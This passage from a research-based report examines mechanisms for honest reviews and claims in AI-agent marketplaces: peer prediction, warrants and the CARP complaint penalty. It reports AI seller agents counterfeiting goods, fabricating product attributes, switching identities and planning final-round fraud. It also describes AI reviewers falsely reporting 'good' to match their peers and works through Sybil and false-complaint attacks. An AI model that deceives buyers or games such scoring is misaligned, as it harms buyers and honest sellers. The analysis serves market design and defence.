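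In the third case, only some reviewers collude, they cannot share money, and the rest are honest. Payments can then make honesty each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders do, as long as colluders make up no more than half of the group. However, in Jurca and Faltings's 5,000 randomly generated problems, the cost rose exponentially once colluders exceeded about a third of the group.

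The last case is a Sybil attack in which the controller cares only about its identities' total earnings. One honest reviewer outside the coalition was usually enough to make truthful reporting the coalition's most profitable strategy, though costs again rose steeply when the coalition included more than half the reviewers. This result assumes that each identity has actually used the product. The payments also work only if the controller gains less from a false score than the margin built into them. A seller who reviews its own service may gain far more than that, because the score brings in sales.

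### Comparing reports across several products

Multi-task mechanisms score reviewers on several products at once, so that reviewers can't profit by agreeing to give the same answer every time. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) traces how these mechanisms developed. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced the approach in 2013 for questions with two possible answers, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it to more answers in 2016.

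In the basic version, a reviewer earns a point if it agrees with a peer about the same product and loses a point if its report on that product matches the peer's report on a different one. In the worked example, honest reviewers agree 63% of the time about the same product and 50.5% of the time across different products, because "good" is slightly more common than "bad". Their expected score is therefore 0.125. Reviewers who always report "good" agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero, and reviewers who answer at random also score zero on average. The platform doesn't need to know how common good products are.

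In 2020 Kong devised a payment rule with a stronger guarantee. It divides the products that two reviewers have both rated into two batches and counts each combination of answers in each batch. Suppose that in one batch both reported "good" four times, both reported "bad" three times, only the first reported "good" twice, and only the second did once. The batch's score is the determinant of this table of counts, 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10. The payment is the product of the two batches' scores. If either reviewer always gives the same answer, both determinants are zero, and so is the payment. No strategy beats honesty on average, whatever the other reviewer does, if each reviewer follows one strategy throughout and their errors are independent for products of the same true quality.

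When reports can take only two values, the two reviewers must have rated at least four of the same products. That may be difficult in a market as thin as x402.

Multi-task mechanisms still reward collusion that varies from product to product. Suppose two reviewers agree to report "good" whenever the seller's wallet address ends in an even digit and "bad" otherwise. Their reports always match for the same product and match half the time for different products, so the basic rule gives them 0.5, four times the honest score. Under Kong's rule, they earn sixteen times as much as honest reviewers.

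### When two reviewers share a model

Two AI reviewers can have the same effect without conspiring. Suppose they run on the same model, and in 30% of cases one shared judgement decides both reports. Each is as accurate as before, but they agree about the same product 74% of the time. The basic multi-task score rises from 0.125 to 0.236, even though the second report adds less information. If the two always give the same report, the score is 0.495.

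The payments can also discourage an agent from reporting an error it has found. Suppose a service delivers a polished file full of invented records. One agent checks the records and finds the fraud, but it knows that the other reviewers run on a model that usually misses such fraud, so it expects a peer to report "good" with 95% probability. Under the logarithmic payments in the example, an honest "bad" earns −0.87 on average and a false "good" earns −0.44. A false "good" earns more whenever the agent thinks the peer is more than 54% likely to report "good".

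Miller and colleagues described a human version of this problem. An economist on an interdisciplinary panel might guess what the computer scientists will think and adjust a report to match. They suggested asking for separate ratings on each aspect, so that a reviewer's extra knowledge no longer helps to predict the peer's answer. Separate scores for delivery, format and accuracy might help with AI reviewers, but the reviewers would still share the same error about accuracy. Different language models share some errors, but copies of one model share more, so an owner who wants to earn more from reviews would also have a reason to choose the most popular model.

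Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a partial remedy, designed for paid labelling tasks in which workers may copy their answers from a chatbot. The platform has a language model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answers. It compares how often a worker and a peer agree on the same question with how often the worker's answer to one question matches the peer's answer to another question in the same group. Workers who copy that model match their peers about equally often in both cases, so they score close to zero.

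They tested this on real labels for offensive comments and for preferences between chatbot answers, replacing some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters, up to 20% of all workers, copied GPT-4, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On the preference data, a genuine worker outscored a cheater 85% of the time under the new rule, compared with 70% under the older multi-task rule. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, that rate was 77% or less under the new rule and 43% or less under the older one, which is worse than guessing. On the three sets of labels for comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

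The correction works best when the platform samples the same model that the cheaters use. Even then, some shared error remains, and the correction can fail against reviewers who form their own answer and then blend it with the model's. A platform for AI reviewers could adapt the method by asking popular models to rate each service from its listing alone, then comparing services with the same predicted rating, so that reviewers who ignored the delivered work would gain little. But this wouldn't remove errors that models make when they examine the work itself, because guesses based on the listing don't contain those errors.

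### Scoring written reviews and language models' answers

The original method needs a small set of possible reports, such as one to five stars. Language models can extend it to text because they can estimate how likely one passage is given another. Lu and colleagues did this for written peer reviews in 2024. According to the survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the resulting scores could distinguish human reviews from those generated by a language model.

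Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used a similar score for language models' answers in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how likely each answer is before and after reading one of the others. An answer scores

ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer),

added up over all the other answers. Applied to reviews, "half the fields were empty" would score well if it made another buyer's complaint about missing data easier to predict. Empty praise would add little.

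To test whether the score could restore honesty, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and never saw the correct answers. Peer prediction worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

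A weaker expert sometimes worked better. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues argue that an expert that can solve the problem alone gains little from an honest answer, while a weak one depends on it. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, so the method may suit reviews of code or data better than reviews that involve taste.

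Collusion remained a problem. In groups of four models, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored deceptive models higher than honest ones once half the group was deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert still scored honest models higher when half the group was deceptive, but its results were mixed when three of the four were. The theoretical guarantees cover only a participant that lies alone.

Scoring text is cheap enough for larger purchases. Qiu and colleagues needed 20 to 80 hours of processor time to compare two models on about 37,000 questions. At $2 an hour, that costs 0.1 to 0.4 cents a question.

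*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied Kong's payment to AI judges. Three models of about 7 billion parameters each judged whether another model's answers were correct. The payments changed how likely each judge was to answer "correct" or "incorrect", without any retraining. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, the judges' majority vote was 70.7% accurate, compared with 60.0% for the best competing method and 62.7% for the strongest judge on its own.

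Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent because the models run separately. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes even when they run separately, and two of the three judges were Qwen models. The procedure improved accuracy on these questions, but that doesn't show that the judges' errors were independent.

### Limiting the influence of untested reviewers

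Resnick and Sami's 2007 influence limiter does not pay reviewers. It gives a new reviewer almost no influence over the forecast a reader sees, and increases that influence only when the reviewer's ratings bring the forecast closer to the reader's own later rating.

Suppose the forecast for a product is 0.55, and a new reviewer's report would raise it to 0.66. If the reviewer starts with an influence of 0.01, the forecast moves only 1% of the way, to about 0.551. The reader then buys the product and likes it. Moving the forecast all the way to 0.66 would have reduced its squared error by about 0.09, so the reviewer's influence grows by about 9%. If the reader had disliked the product, the reviewer's influence would have shrunk.

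The harm a reviewer can do to the forecasts is therefore limited to the good it has already done plus its small starting influence. A thousand Sybils with a starting influence of 0.01 could still do considerable damage together, so the platform has to start newcomers much lower if identities are free. A lower start delays honest reviewers less than it may seem, because influence grows by a percentage with each useful report. A reviewer who started at 0.01 would reach full influence after about 55 reports as useful as the one above, and one who started at a millionth would need about 165.

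That is still a long wait where sellers come and go quickly. The limit is also measured in forecasting errors rather than money, so an attacker could earn influence on one-cent services and use it to promote a $50 fraud, unless the platform weights each purchase by its value. Shared errors matter less here than in peer prediction, because the reader judges from its own experience whether a rating was useful. But if the reader runs on the same model as the reviewers, a polished but false file can fool them all.

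### Whether payment changes what an agent writes

Miller and colleagues assume that reviewers want to maximise their expected earnings. An AI reviewer may not want money, and the payment normally goes to its principal. Qiu and colleagues say the scores can influence a model if developers train it on them or if it reasons about how to maximise them, and their retraining experiment tested the first of these. Chen and colleagues put the payment into a formula that adjusts the judges' answers, so their experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond to an offer of money either.

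Payments could still work through the agent's owner. An owner who earns more from honest reviews might choose a more careful model, give it more time to check purchases or tell it to report every failure. But the owner could also accept a bribe and tell the agent to write a favourable review. Sellers' agents have responded to penalties in experiments, but a review payment of a few cents is a much weaker incentive than losing a large deposit.

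If an agent already reports honestly by default, the payment may only need to cover the cost of the review. Explaining the scoring rule to the agent could do harm, because a capable agent can work out when a false report pays more. A direct test would have agents review services with known faults, and vary whether they know the payment rule, whether a seller offers a bribe, and whether the other reviewers run on the same model.

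## Third answer: make false claims costly

Even if every buyer rated honestly, some sellers could still profit from cheating. A bad rating arrives after the buyer has paid, and it can only reduce the seller's future sales. That matters little to a seller who is about to leave or can return under a new name. Some designers therefore want a separate penalty for false claims. In one design, the seller stakes money on a claim, which is known as a warrant. In another, once complaints exceed a normal level, the platform cuts the seller's reputation by enough to make lying unprofitable.

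### How sellers beat honest ratings

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested five published rating systems in a simulated market where every buyer told the truth. A hundred buyers chose among 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random on half their sales, and a third followed a scripted strategy. An honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit. A cheat delivered nothing and kept the whole price, and the buyer found out 14 days later.

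The scripts exploited weaknesses that Kerr and Cohen had listed earlier. Sellers can whitewash, cheat before leaving, or use small honest sales to prepare a large fraud. They can also cheat many buyers before the first complaint, because ratings appear after a delay. Buyers who rely only on their own experience are exposed until they have found some good sellers.

| Strategy | Profit against the most resistant system (honest seller = 100%) | Profit against the least resistant system |
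|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random on half of sales | 0% | 122% |
| Deliver small orders, cheat on large ones | 35% | 225% |
| Stay honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, then change accounts | 59% | 270% |
| Always cheat, and keep changing accounts | 229% | 5,573% |
| Offer the same goods under many accounts | 307% | 521% |
| All of these scripts at once, except random cheating and duplicate offers | 288% | 6,765% |

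The sellers did not need to know which system they faced, because they ran several scripts at once under separate accounts, and the ones that worked made money. The duplicate offers did not involve cheating a buyer. If one seller makes nine of the ten offers for a product and all ten have equal ratings, a buyer will probably pick that seller.

Basic Trunits, one of the five systems, already used a kind of stake. A seller needs enough units of trust to cover each sale, and the market's operator holds those units until the buyer reports. Honest sellers get them back with a bonus, while cheats lose them. Larger sales need more units, so sellers who built a record on small orders and then cheated on large ones earned only 35% of an honest seller's profit. But new sellers received their first units free, and sellers who kept changing accounts earned 292% of an honest seller's profit. A stake therefore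 has to be something new accounts don't come with, such as money.

Ratings do affect real sellers. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked eBay sellers and found that a first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%. Later negative ratings came 25% faster and had much less effect. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. They may have been exploiting a good reputation before they left. But the same pattern could also come from struggling sellers who shipped late for a month and then gave up, so it doesn't show how much of the poor service was deliberate.

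### What a stake adds to the calculation

In the inequality from the start, honest work pays as long as the saving from cheating, *s*, is no more than *q* × *m* × *d* / (1 − *d*), the expected loss of future profit. A warrant adds a second loss. If the seller stakes *w* on the claim and loses it with probability *p* when the claim is false, honesty pays as long as

*s* ≤ *q* × *m* × *d* / (1 − *d*) + *p* × *w*.

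The new term does not contain *d*, so it is the same for a seller who plans to stay for years and one who will leave tomorrow. Taking a new name doesn't help the seller either, because the money is locked up before the sale.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market for AI agents. In this market, a high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, so an honest sale earns $4. A low-quality product costs $2, so a seller who passes it off as high-quality earns $6. Selling it honestly, at $3, would earn $1. A warrant on a high-quality claim puts $8 at stake. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, and every such challenge succeeds, cheating under a warrant earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. This is less than the $4 earned by honestly selling a high-quality product once *p* exceeds one quarter.

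A buyer pays $1 to challenge and receives the $8 if the claim was false. Challenging is worthwhile if the buyer thinks the chance of winning is more than one in eight. A cheated buyer who challenges gains $3 overall, compared with a $4 gain from an honest purchase and a $4 loss from being cheated with no way to challenge.

The threshold of one quarter applies to a seller who could have made the good product. A seller who can make only the poor product earns just $1 from an honest sale, so buyers must challenge more than five eighths of its false claims to deter it. A fraudster who delivers nothing has no production cost and earns 8 − 8*p* dollars, so it profits unless every victim challenges. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) proposes a stricter rule intended to make cheating lose money outright. The stake should exceed the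 price minus the cost of the poor product, divided by the chance of a challenge. At TruthMarketTwin's prices, an $8 stake meets that rule only if buyers challenge more than 75% of false claims.

### TruthMarketTwin

Each run of TruthMarketTwin had ten sellers and ten buyers trading for ten rounds, all running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In each round, the sellers chose what to make, what to advertise and, in one version of the market, whether to attach a warrant. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price, any warrant and the seller's count of positive and negative ratings. They learned the true quality after paying, then rated the seller. Lei and colleagues ran every condition five times.

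| Average per run | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Counterfeit sales (poor product sold as good) | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Buyers and honest sellers split the gain from a good product equally, while a counterfeit sale gives the seller $6 at the buyer's expense. Both sides did better with warrants because sellers made more good products, 365 per run instead of 216.

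It is less clear that the stakes caused the improvement. The 14 remaining counterfeit sales earned sellers $84, or exactly $6 each, and buyers' gains match what they would have been without compensation. So either no seller lost a stake or the published totals leave out the penalties. Most likely, the remaining cheats sold without a warrant and buyers bought anyway. Every listed product sold, and buyers had up to $600 to spend in each round, while the goods on offer cost on average about $240 with ratings alone and $330 with warrants.

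Under these conditions, a seller who cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale in both markets, since bad ratings didn't reduce sales and a cheating seller could skip the warrant. GPT-4o cheated on about 13% of sales with ratings alone and 3% with warrants. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that theory predicts complete deception in the first market, and they treat the difference between that prediction and their result as a finding about how language models behave. Sellers' written reasoning also changed, from repairing damaged ratings to planning quality and advertising truthfully, and they conclude that enforcement changes how agents reason. But the instructions may have caused the change, since sellers in the second market read about a "Truth Warrant" and saw worked examples of the penalty for lying. Running the same market with the same wording and a stake of zero would separate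 the two explanations.

Warrants would be more effective if buyers refused any claim of high quality that lacked one. Honest sellers would then attach warrants, which cost them nothing as long as the claim is true, and cheats would have to choose between risking $8 and selling nothing. Lei and colleagues show that this outcome is stable if buyers always choose what is best for them, which their GPT-4o buyers evidently did not do.

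### Pressure and the price war

In a second set of runs, sellers could exchange messages. Lei and colleagues started the conversation with bad news, such as higher platform fees, a loan payment due in seven days, or price cuts of 18% to 25% by competitors.

| Message to sellers | Counterfeit sales, ratings alone | Counterfeit sales, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
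| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Warrants nearly eliminated cheating in two cases but made little difference in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants work worst when competition squeezes profit margins. But the platform set all prices in this market, so the message about a price war changed no one's margin. A real price cut wouldn't necessarily weaken the warrant. If the good product sold for $6.40 instead of $8, an honest sale would earn $2.40 and a counterfeit $4.40. The difference would still be $2, so an $8 stake would keep the threshold at one quarter. If the stake also fell to $6.40, the threshold would rise to about 31%. With five runs per condition and a spread between runs of about seven sales, the price-war result is too uncertain to explain with much confidence.

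Cheating under ratings alone differed surprisingly between the two tables. Sellers cheated on fewer than ten sales per run when they had just received bad news, but on 45.8 when there was no message and no conversation. In a separate set of runs on intentions, also under ratings alone, they listed 132 counterfeits. Cheating therefore differed more between set-ups under ratings alone than it did between ratings and warrants. The warrant effect went in the same direction in all four comparisons, but its size could be quite different in another market.

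### Whether sellers planned to cheat

In the runs on intentions, every seller answered five questions each round about possible ways to exploit the ratings. The simulation then kept these questions out of the sellers' memory. All of the sellers said they would switch to poor products in the final round, and 63% of answers favoured returning under a new identity. Support was lower for exploiting buyers at the start (43%), using low prices to gain a good reputation (23%) and cheating while ratings were delayed (16%).

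The questions may have prompted some of these plans. The one about the final round asked sellers to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would disappear, and to choose between maximising profit with poor products and staying honest. The one about identities described sellers as having collected many bad reviews through past fraud, whether or not they had. A seller who accepts that premise and chooses a fresh start isn't necessarily planning a fraud.

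The sellers' actions are better evidence. Sellers changed identities about 10.6 times per run, or roughly once each. They also mentioned deception more often in their written reasoning for counterfeit listings in rounds eight to ten under ratings alone, but not with warrants. This supports the worry about sellers who are about to leave, though much less strongly than a figure of 100% would.

### Human buyers and a perfect judge

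*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 250 people acted as buyers in about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. In the experiment, staked claims limited deception by AI sellers. According to a summary on Boston University's *research papers* page, language-model agents wrote the advertisements, and warrants also raised honest advertisers' profits.

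*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value*, by the same group, details an experiment with the same number of participants. Half shopped in a market with ratings, and half in one that also had warrants. For up to seven rounds, all participants saw seven products at a time from automated sellers, which could change their brand after any round at no cost. Warranted products cost $12 instead of $10.

A warrant was associated with an extra 0.31 units sold per product and round, and each additional net positive rating with an extra 0.16. The working paper concludes that warrants are nearly twice as effective as reputation, but this compares having a warrant with gaining a single rating point, and a seller can keep gaining points. Two more positive ratings were associated with about as many extra sales as a warrant, and ten with far more. The result for newcomers is more useful: products with warrants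 made their first sale about 3.3 rounds earlier, almost half the length of the game. In a market like x402, where most sellers have no record, a stake could be one of the few signals available.

The design called for a jury of fellow users to decide whether a challenged claim was false, but the experiment replaced the jury with a program that knew the true quality. TruthMarketTwin also checked each challenge against the true quality. Both studies therefore show how people and agents behave when the judge is never wrong, costs almost nothing and can't take bribes.

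Sellers may also be unwilling to take part. Firms that guarantee products or services often gain substantial business, according to Truth on the Market's *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)*, but under an ordinary guarantee the firm decides who gets a refund. The start-up TruthSeal tried to persuade companies to guarantee the truth of their statements with money, but its *Truth Seal Corp. Obituary* reports that they were reluctant to pay for an untested idea that seemed to expose them to needless challenges.

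### CARP: a penalty based on complaints

Many claims are too expensive to check. For example, a platform cannot test every jacket that a seller calls waterproof. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty called CARP that uses only the rate of complaints.

The researchers first checked whether instructions could prevent false claims. AI sellers wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues, seeing some of each product's true attributes and free to add others. Even when the sellers were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the attributes they added under competitive pressure were false, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. Rewording the instruction as a polite request, a strict rule or an ethical appeal did not reliably help. Describing the penalty for lying reliably lowered the rate of false attributes only for the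 two closed models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their rates stayed above 40%.

These rates come from prompts that pushed the seller hard away from honesty. One told the seller that its only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Another warned that omitting any attribute a top competitor listed would lose the sale, and told the seller to ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could easily take to include the line about honesty. The rates therefore show how agents behave when an owner demands sales above all else and mentions honesty in passing, rather than how often they lie by default.

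The penalty has to work with a noisy signal. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. Let *h* be the share of buyers whom a seller misleads, *a* the chance that a misled buyer complains, and *b* the chance that a satisfied one does. The complaint rate, apart from random variation, is

*D* = *a* × *h* + *b* × (1 − *h*).

The simplest penalty would be a constant *c* times *D*, but this also punishes honest sellers. If *b* is 5% and *c* is 3, an honest seller loses 0.15 every round on a reputation scale from 0 to 1. If reputations recover by half the distance to 1 each round, the seller settles at 0.7, or three and a half stars out of five.

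CARP instead forgives complaints up to a threshold *t*, slightly above the normal rate of mistakes. For a seller with reputation *r*, the penalty is

*c* × (1 + *k* × *r*) × (*D* − *t*),

or zero if *D* is below *t*. Yang and colleagues set *t* at about 7.5%. A platform can estimate the normal rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, provided that near-honest sellers are the largest group.

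The factor with *k* makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. In their model, misled buyers are about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect score. Setting *k* to 3.6 makes each excess complaint against a seller with a perfect score count 4.6 times as much, which cancels the difference. The 4.6 is an assumption, and they leave estimating the real number from audits to later work.

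In simulated markets with 30 competing sellers, honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under CARP, 96% under each of three established methods, and 91% under a flat penalty. Without the forgiveness band, CARP's harsher treatment of good reputations cut honest sellers' sales to 89%. CARP also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four language models Yang and colleagues tried.

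### The note that made the penalty work

The penalty protected buyers partly by steering them away from liars, but on its own it hardly changed what sellers wrote. A short note, which Yang and colleagues call SPARC, did change it. Sellers received the note after a round in which their reputation fell. It attributed the drop in their score and sales to something they had changed, and ended with "Reverse that specific change this round." It did not mention honesty or identify the claim at fault.

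To find out what caused the change, they compared four groups of sellers:

- a group with neither a penalty nor a note
- a group with no penalty that received a neutral note about reviewing its work
- a group with the penalty and the neutral note
- a group with the penalty and the SPARC note

The first three groups fabricated at about the same rate. In the fourth, keeping the note in place after the first drop in reputation cut the share of false attributes by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the closed ones. The open models had fabricated the most. When the note appeared only in rounds after a drop, sellers resumed making false claims as soon as their reputation recovered.

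Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since sellers lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying reduced their sales. But the note also contained instructions, which the neutral note did not, and the persistent version added a warning not to bring the change back. A fifth group, given the SPARC text but no real penalty, would show how much of the effect was obedience. In a separate test, sellers read in every round how false claims led to complaints and lost sales. They often reasoned correctly about the link, but about half of the attributes they added were still false.

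A real platform could put such a note in the message that reports a lower rating, but it could not make the seller's agent act on it. An owner who wants to cheat can filter out the message or tell the agent to ignore it, and an honest owner needs the note less. The note is most likely to help a seller whose agent has started to exaggerate without the owner noticing. The main comparison tested every penalty on sellers that used the note, so CARP would protect buyers less well from sellers that discard it.

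### When complaints stop being informative

A careful liar can stay within the forgiveness band. Suppose that 60% of misled buyers complain, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and a seller is penalized only if more than 7.5% of all its buyers complain. A seller that misleads a share *h* of its buyers reaches that threshold when 0.6*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*) = 0.075. This gives *h* = 4.5%, so the seller can mislead about one buyer in 22 without a penalty. If only 10% of misled buyers complain, it can mislead half of its buyers, and if only 7.5% do, it can mislead all of them.

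CARP therefore fails when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, but it holds up fairly well before that point. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the best possible liar misled 2.3% of buyers under normal conditions, 8.8% when the chance that a misled buyer complained fell to 30%, and 12.5% when false complaints quadrupled to 20%. Language models told to stay just inside the band misjudged it and lost their reputations. This is only weak reassurance, because a seller could use an ordinary program to do the calculation.

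The complaint rate could be very low for some kinds of AI service. An agent that buys a dataset notices an empty field at once, but it may never find out that a plausible record is false. If all the buyers run on a model that misses the same errors, none will complain about them. AI buyers also tend to prefer listings padded with false features, which increases the reward for lying.

CARP also does little about the two problems that motivated this approach. A seller that is leaving has no use for its reputation, and one with a bad score can open a new account. Yang and colleagues did not let sellers change accounts. A warrant applies in both cases, as long as someone challenges the claim and someone else can judge it.

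### If the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the judge upholds a share *u* of justified challenges and a share *v* of unjustified ones. At TruthMarketTwin's prices, a buyer who received a good product can pay $1 for a chance *v* of winning $8. If *v* exceeds one eighth, challenging honest sellers is profitable on average, and agents could do it after every purchase. An honest seller would then lose an average of at least $1 of its $4 profit on each sale, and all $4 if the judge upheld half of the unjustified challenges.

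A higher fee can prevent this. It should exceed *v* × $8, so that false challenges lose money, and stay below *u* × $8, so that justified ones remain worthwhile. With a judge who upholds 80% of justified challenges and 10% of unjustified ones, any fee between $0.80 and $6.40 satisfies both conditions. But a higher fee also discourages buyers with weaker evidence, and deterring sellers depends on how many false claims buyers challenge. If a buyer's agent notices 40% of counterfeits and challenges half of those, it challenges only 20% of false claims. Even with a perfect judge, the stake would then have to rise from $8 to more than $10 to deter sellers.

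TruthMarketTwin required a separate stake for each unit. A data service might prefer to put up one sum for a claim it makes to thousands of customers. But if that sum goes to the first successful challenger, the seller can have a Sybil buy the product, challenge the claim and collect the money before any real customer does, losing only the fees. Separate stakes prevent this but tie up more money. If each stake equals the price and challenges are allowed for a week, a seller always has a week's revenue locked up, which is hardest on honest newcomers.

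This approach doesn't suit every claim. A judge can check whether a file contains 10,000 rows or whether a server answered within a second. To check whether data is "accurate", the judge needs a definition of the word and a sample to test, and whether a translation is "excellent" is largely a matter of opinion. For one-cent purchases, a paid evaluator would usually cost more than the sale.

### A campaign of false complaints

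Neither TruthMarketTwin nor CARP's simulations include raters who collude or rivals who complain falsely. Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers for later work, and their model treats unjustified complaints as random mistakes. The formula makes it possible to estimate the effect of a deliberate campaign of false complaints.

A rival can use Sybil buyers to damage an honest seller that has a perfect reputation, 100 real sales per round and five mistaken complaints. Each Sybil buyer makes one purchase and complains. Three of them use up the forgiveness band, since eight complaints from 103 sales is 7.8%. Nineteen raise the complaint rate to 20.2%, 12.7 percentage points over the threshold. If *c* is 1, the penalty is 4.6 × 0.127, or 0.58, and the seller drops from five stars to about two. Without the extra severity for good reputations, it would lose only about half a star.

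The extra severity is meant to make up for buyers' reluctance to complain about a trusted seller. But a rival's Sybils will complain about any seller, so the extra severity makes the most trusted sellers the most rewarding targets. The damage can also compound. If real sales then fall by half, another nineteen false complaints bring the rate to 31%.

On x402, where a typical purchase costs one cent and the average network fee is under two cents, the nineteen purchases would cost about 50 cents. For an $8 product they would cost $152, but the rival could use or resell what it bought. A campaign against a seller with 10,000 sales per round would need about 270 purchases just to reach the threshold. Small sellers have almost no protection, because a single false complaint puts a seller with ten sales in a round over the threshold.

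Collusion can also protect a seller that misleads its customers. If it misleads half of its 100 real customers, and they complain at the rates in the earlier example, it receives about 32 or 33 complaints. It can bring its complaint rate back under the 7.5% threshold by having Sybils make another 334 purchases without complaining, for less than $6 in network fees. An attacker could also manipulate the threshold. The platform estimates the normal complaint rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, so many fake sellers that trade only with their own Sybils and never receive a complaint could pull the estimate towards zero. Honest sellers would then lose the forgiveness band that keeps their sales intact.

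Warrants resist false complaints better than CARP does, because a challenge has to convince a judge, while a complaint under CARP needs no evidence and costs nothing beyond the purchase. Suppose the rival challenges nineteen honest sales of the $8 product, at a fee of $3 each, before the judge who wrongly upholds 10% of such challenges. It pays $57 in fees and wins about $15 from the seller, for a net cost of about $42. A determined competitor might still find that worth paying, because the seller's public record would also show about two lost challenges.

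A platform could make complaints harder to fake by giving more weight to those from buyers who have spent money with other honest sellers, as payment-based ratings do. It could also use complaints only to decide which claims to examine, and penalize a seller only if the examination confirms a problem. Rivals could then waste the examiner's time but could not ruin a seller just by filing many complaints. The platform should still examine some claims at random, because a liar whose victims never notice would otherwise escape. If it examines one sale in ten and catches every false claim it examines, the stake on TruthMarketTwin's $8 product has to exceed $20 to make honesty the better choice. If it examines one in a hundred, the stake has to exceed $200, which few small sellers could put up for each sale.

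## Fourth answer: rely on a third party that identifies, screens or tests

Warrants need a judge and complaint counts need protection against Sybils, so many platforms, regulators and researchers want a third party to decide who may take part, which reviews count or whether a service works. Experience with open registries supports this approach. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* flagged most reviewers in the ERC-8004 registry as Sybils on all three blockchains it studied.

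In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose an unusually complete version of this approach. Markets would admit an agent, including one created by another agent, only after linking its cryptographic key to the verified legal identity of its owner. The market's operator would check payments for signs of money moving in circles and of price-fixing by supposedly independent agents. Agents would deposit a stake before taking on high-consequence tasks, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found their conduct malicious or negligent. After a breach of trust, the operator could revoke an agent's credentials, freeze its stake and investigate its past transactions.

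These measures support one another. Detecting collusion achieves little if the colluders can return under new keys, and a stake deters fraud only up to the amount staked, whereas victims can sue a known owner for more. But Tomašev and colleagues propose a design without testing it experimentally. They call for a manipulation-proof reputation system but don't specify a rating rule that would provide one. Their design is also meant for a market whose operator controls its connections to the outside world, and x402 is not such a market.

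### What free names cost honest newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows why identity matters. In its model, players meet in random pairs, and each either delivers or cheats. The table gives the player's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner delivers | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player delivers | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player cheats | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

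Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name. After each round, a fraction *a* of the players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. If *a* is 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average.

With permanent names, players can deliver to everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 now and loses at least as much in the next round. If new names are free, the cheater can return as a newcomer, receive deliveries from everyone and cheat again. Players could respond by refusing all trade after a single offence by anyone. In theory that would deter cheating, but an accidental offence, such as one caused by a mistyped key, would also end all trade.

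A sturdier convention makes newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer delivers to an established player, who cheats the newcomer with probability *q*. To see how large *q* must be, consider an established player who is thinking of cheating another one. Cheating gains 1 now. With probability 1 − *a*, the player is still in the market next round, but as a newcomer. It then has a 1 − *a* chance of meeting an established player, and being cheated leaves it 2 worse off than a normal trade. It also gives up its own chance, *a*, of meeting a newcomer and earning an extra 1. Cheating doesn't pay if

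1 ≤ (1 − *a*) × *q* × (2(1 − *a*) + *a*) = (1 − *a*)(2 − *a*) × *q*.

If *a* is 0.1, *q* must be at least 0.585, so established players have to cheat honest newcomers more than half the time. Each time they do, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains only 1, a net loss of 1. This lowers the average payoff per round from 1 to 1 − *a* / (2 − *a*), which is about 0.95 when *a* is 0.1 and 0.86 when a quarter of the players leave each round.

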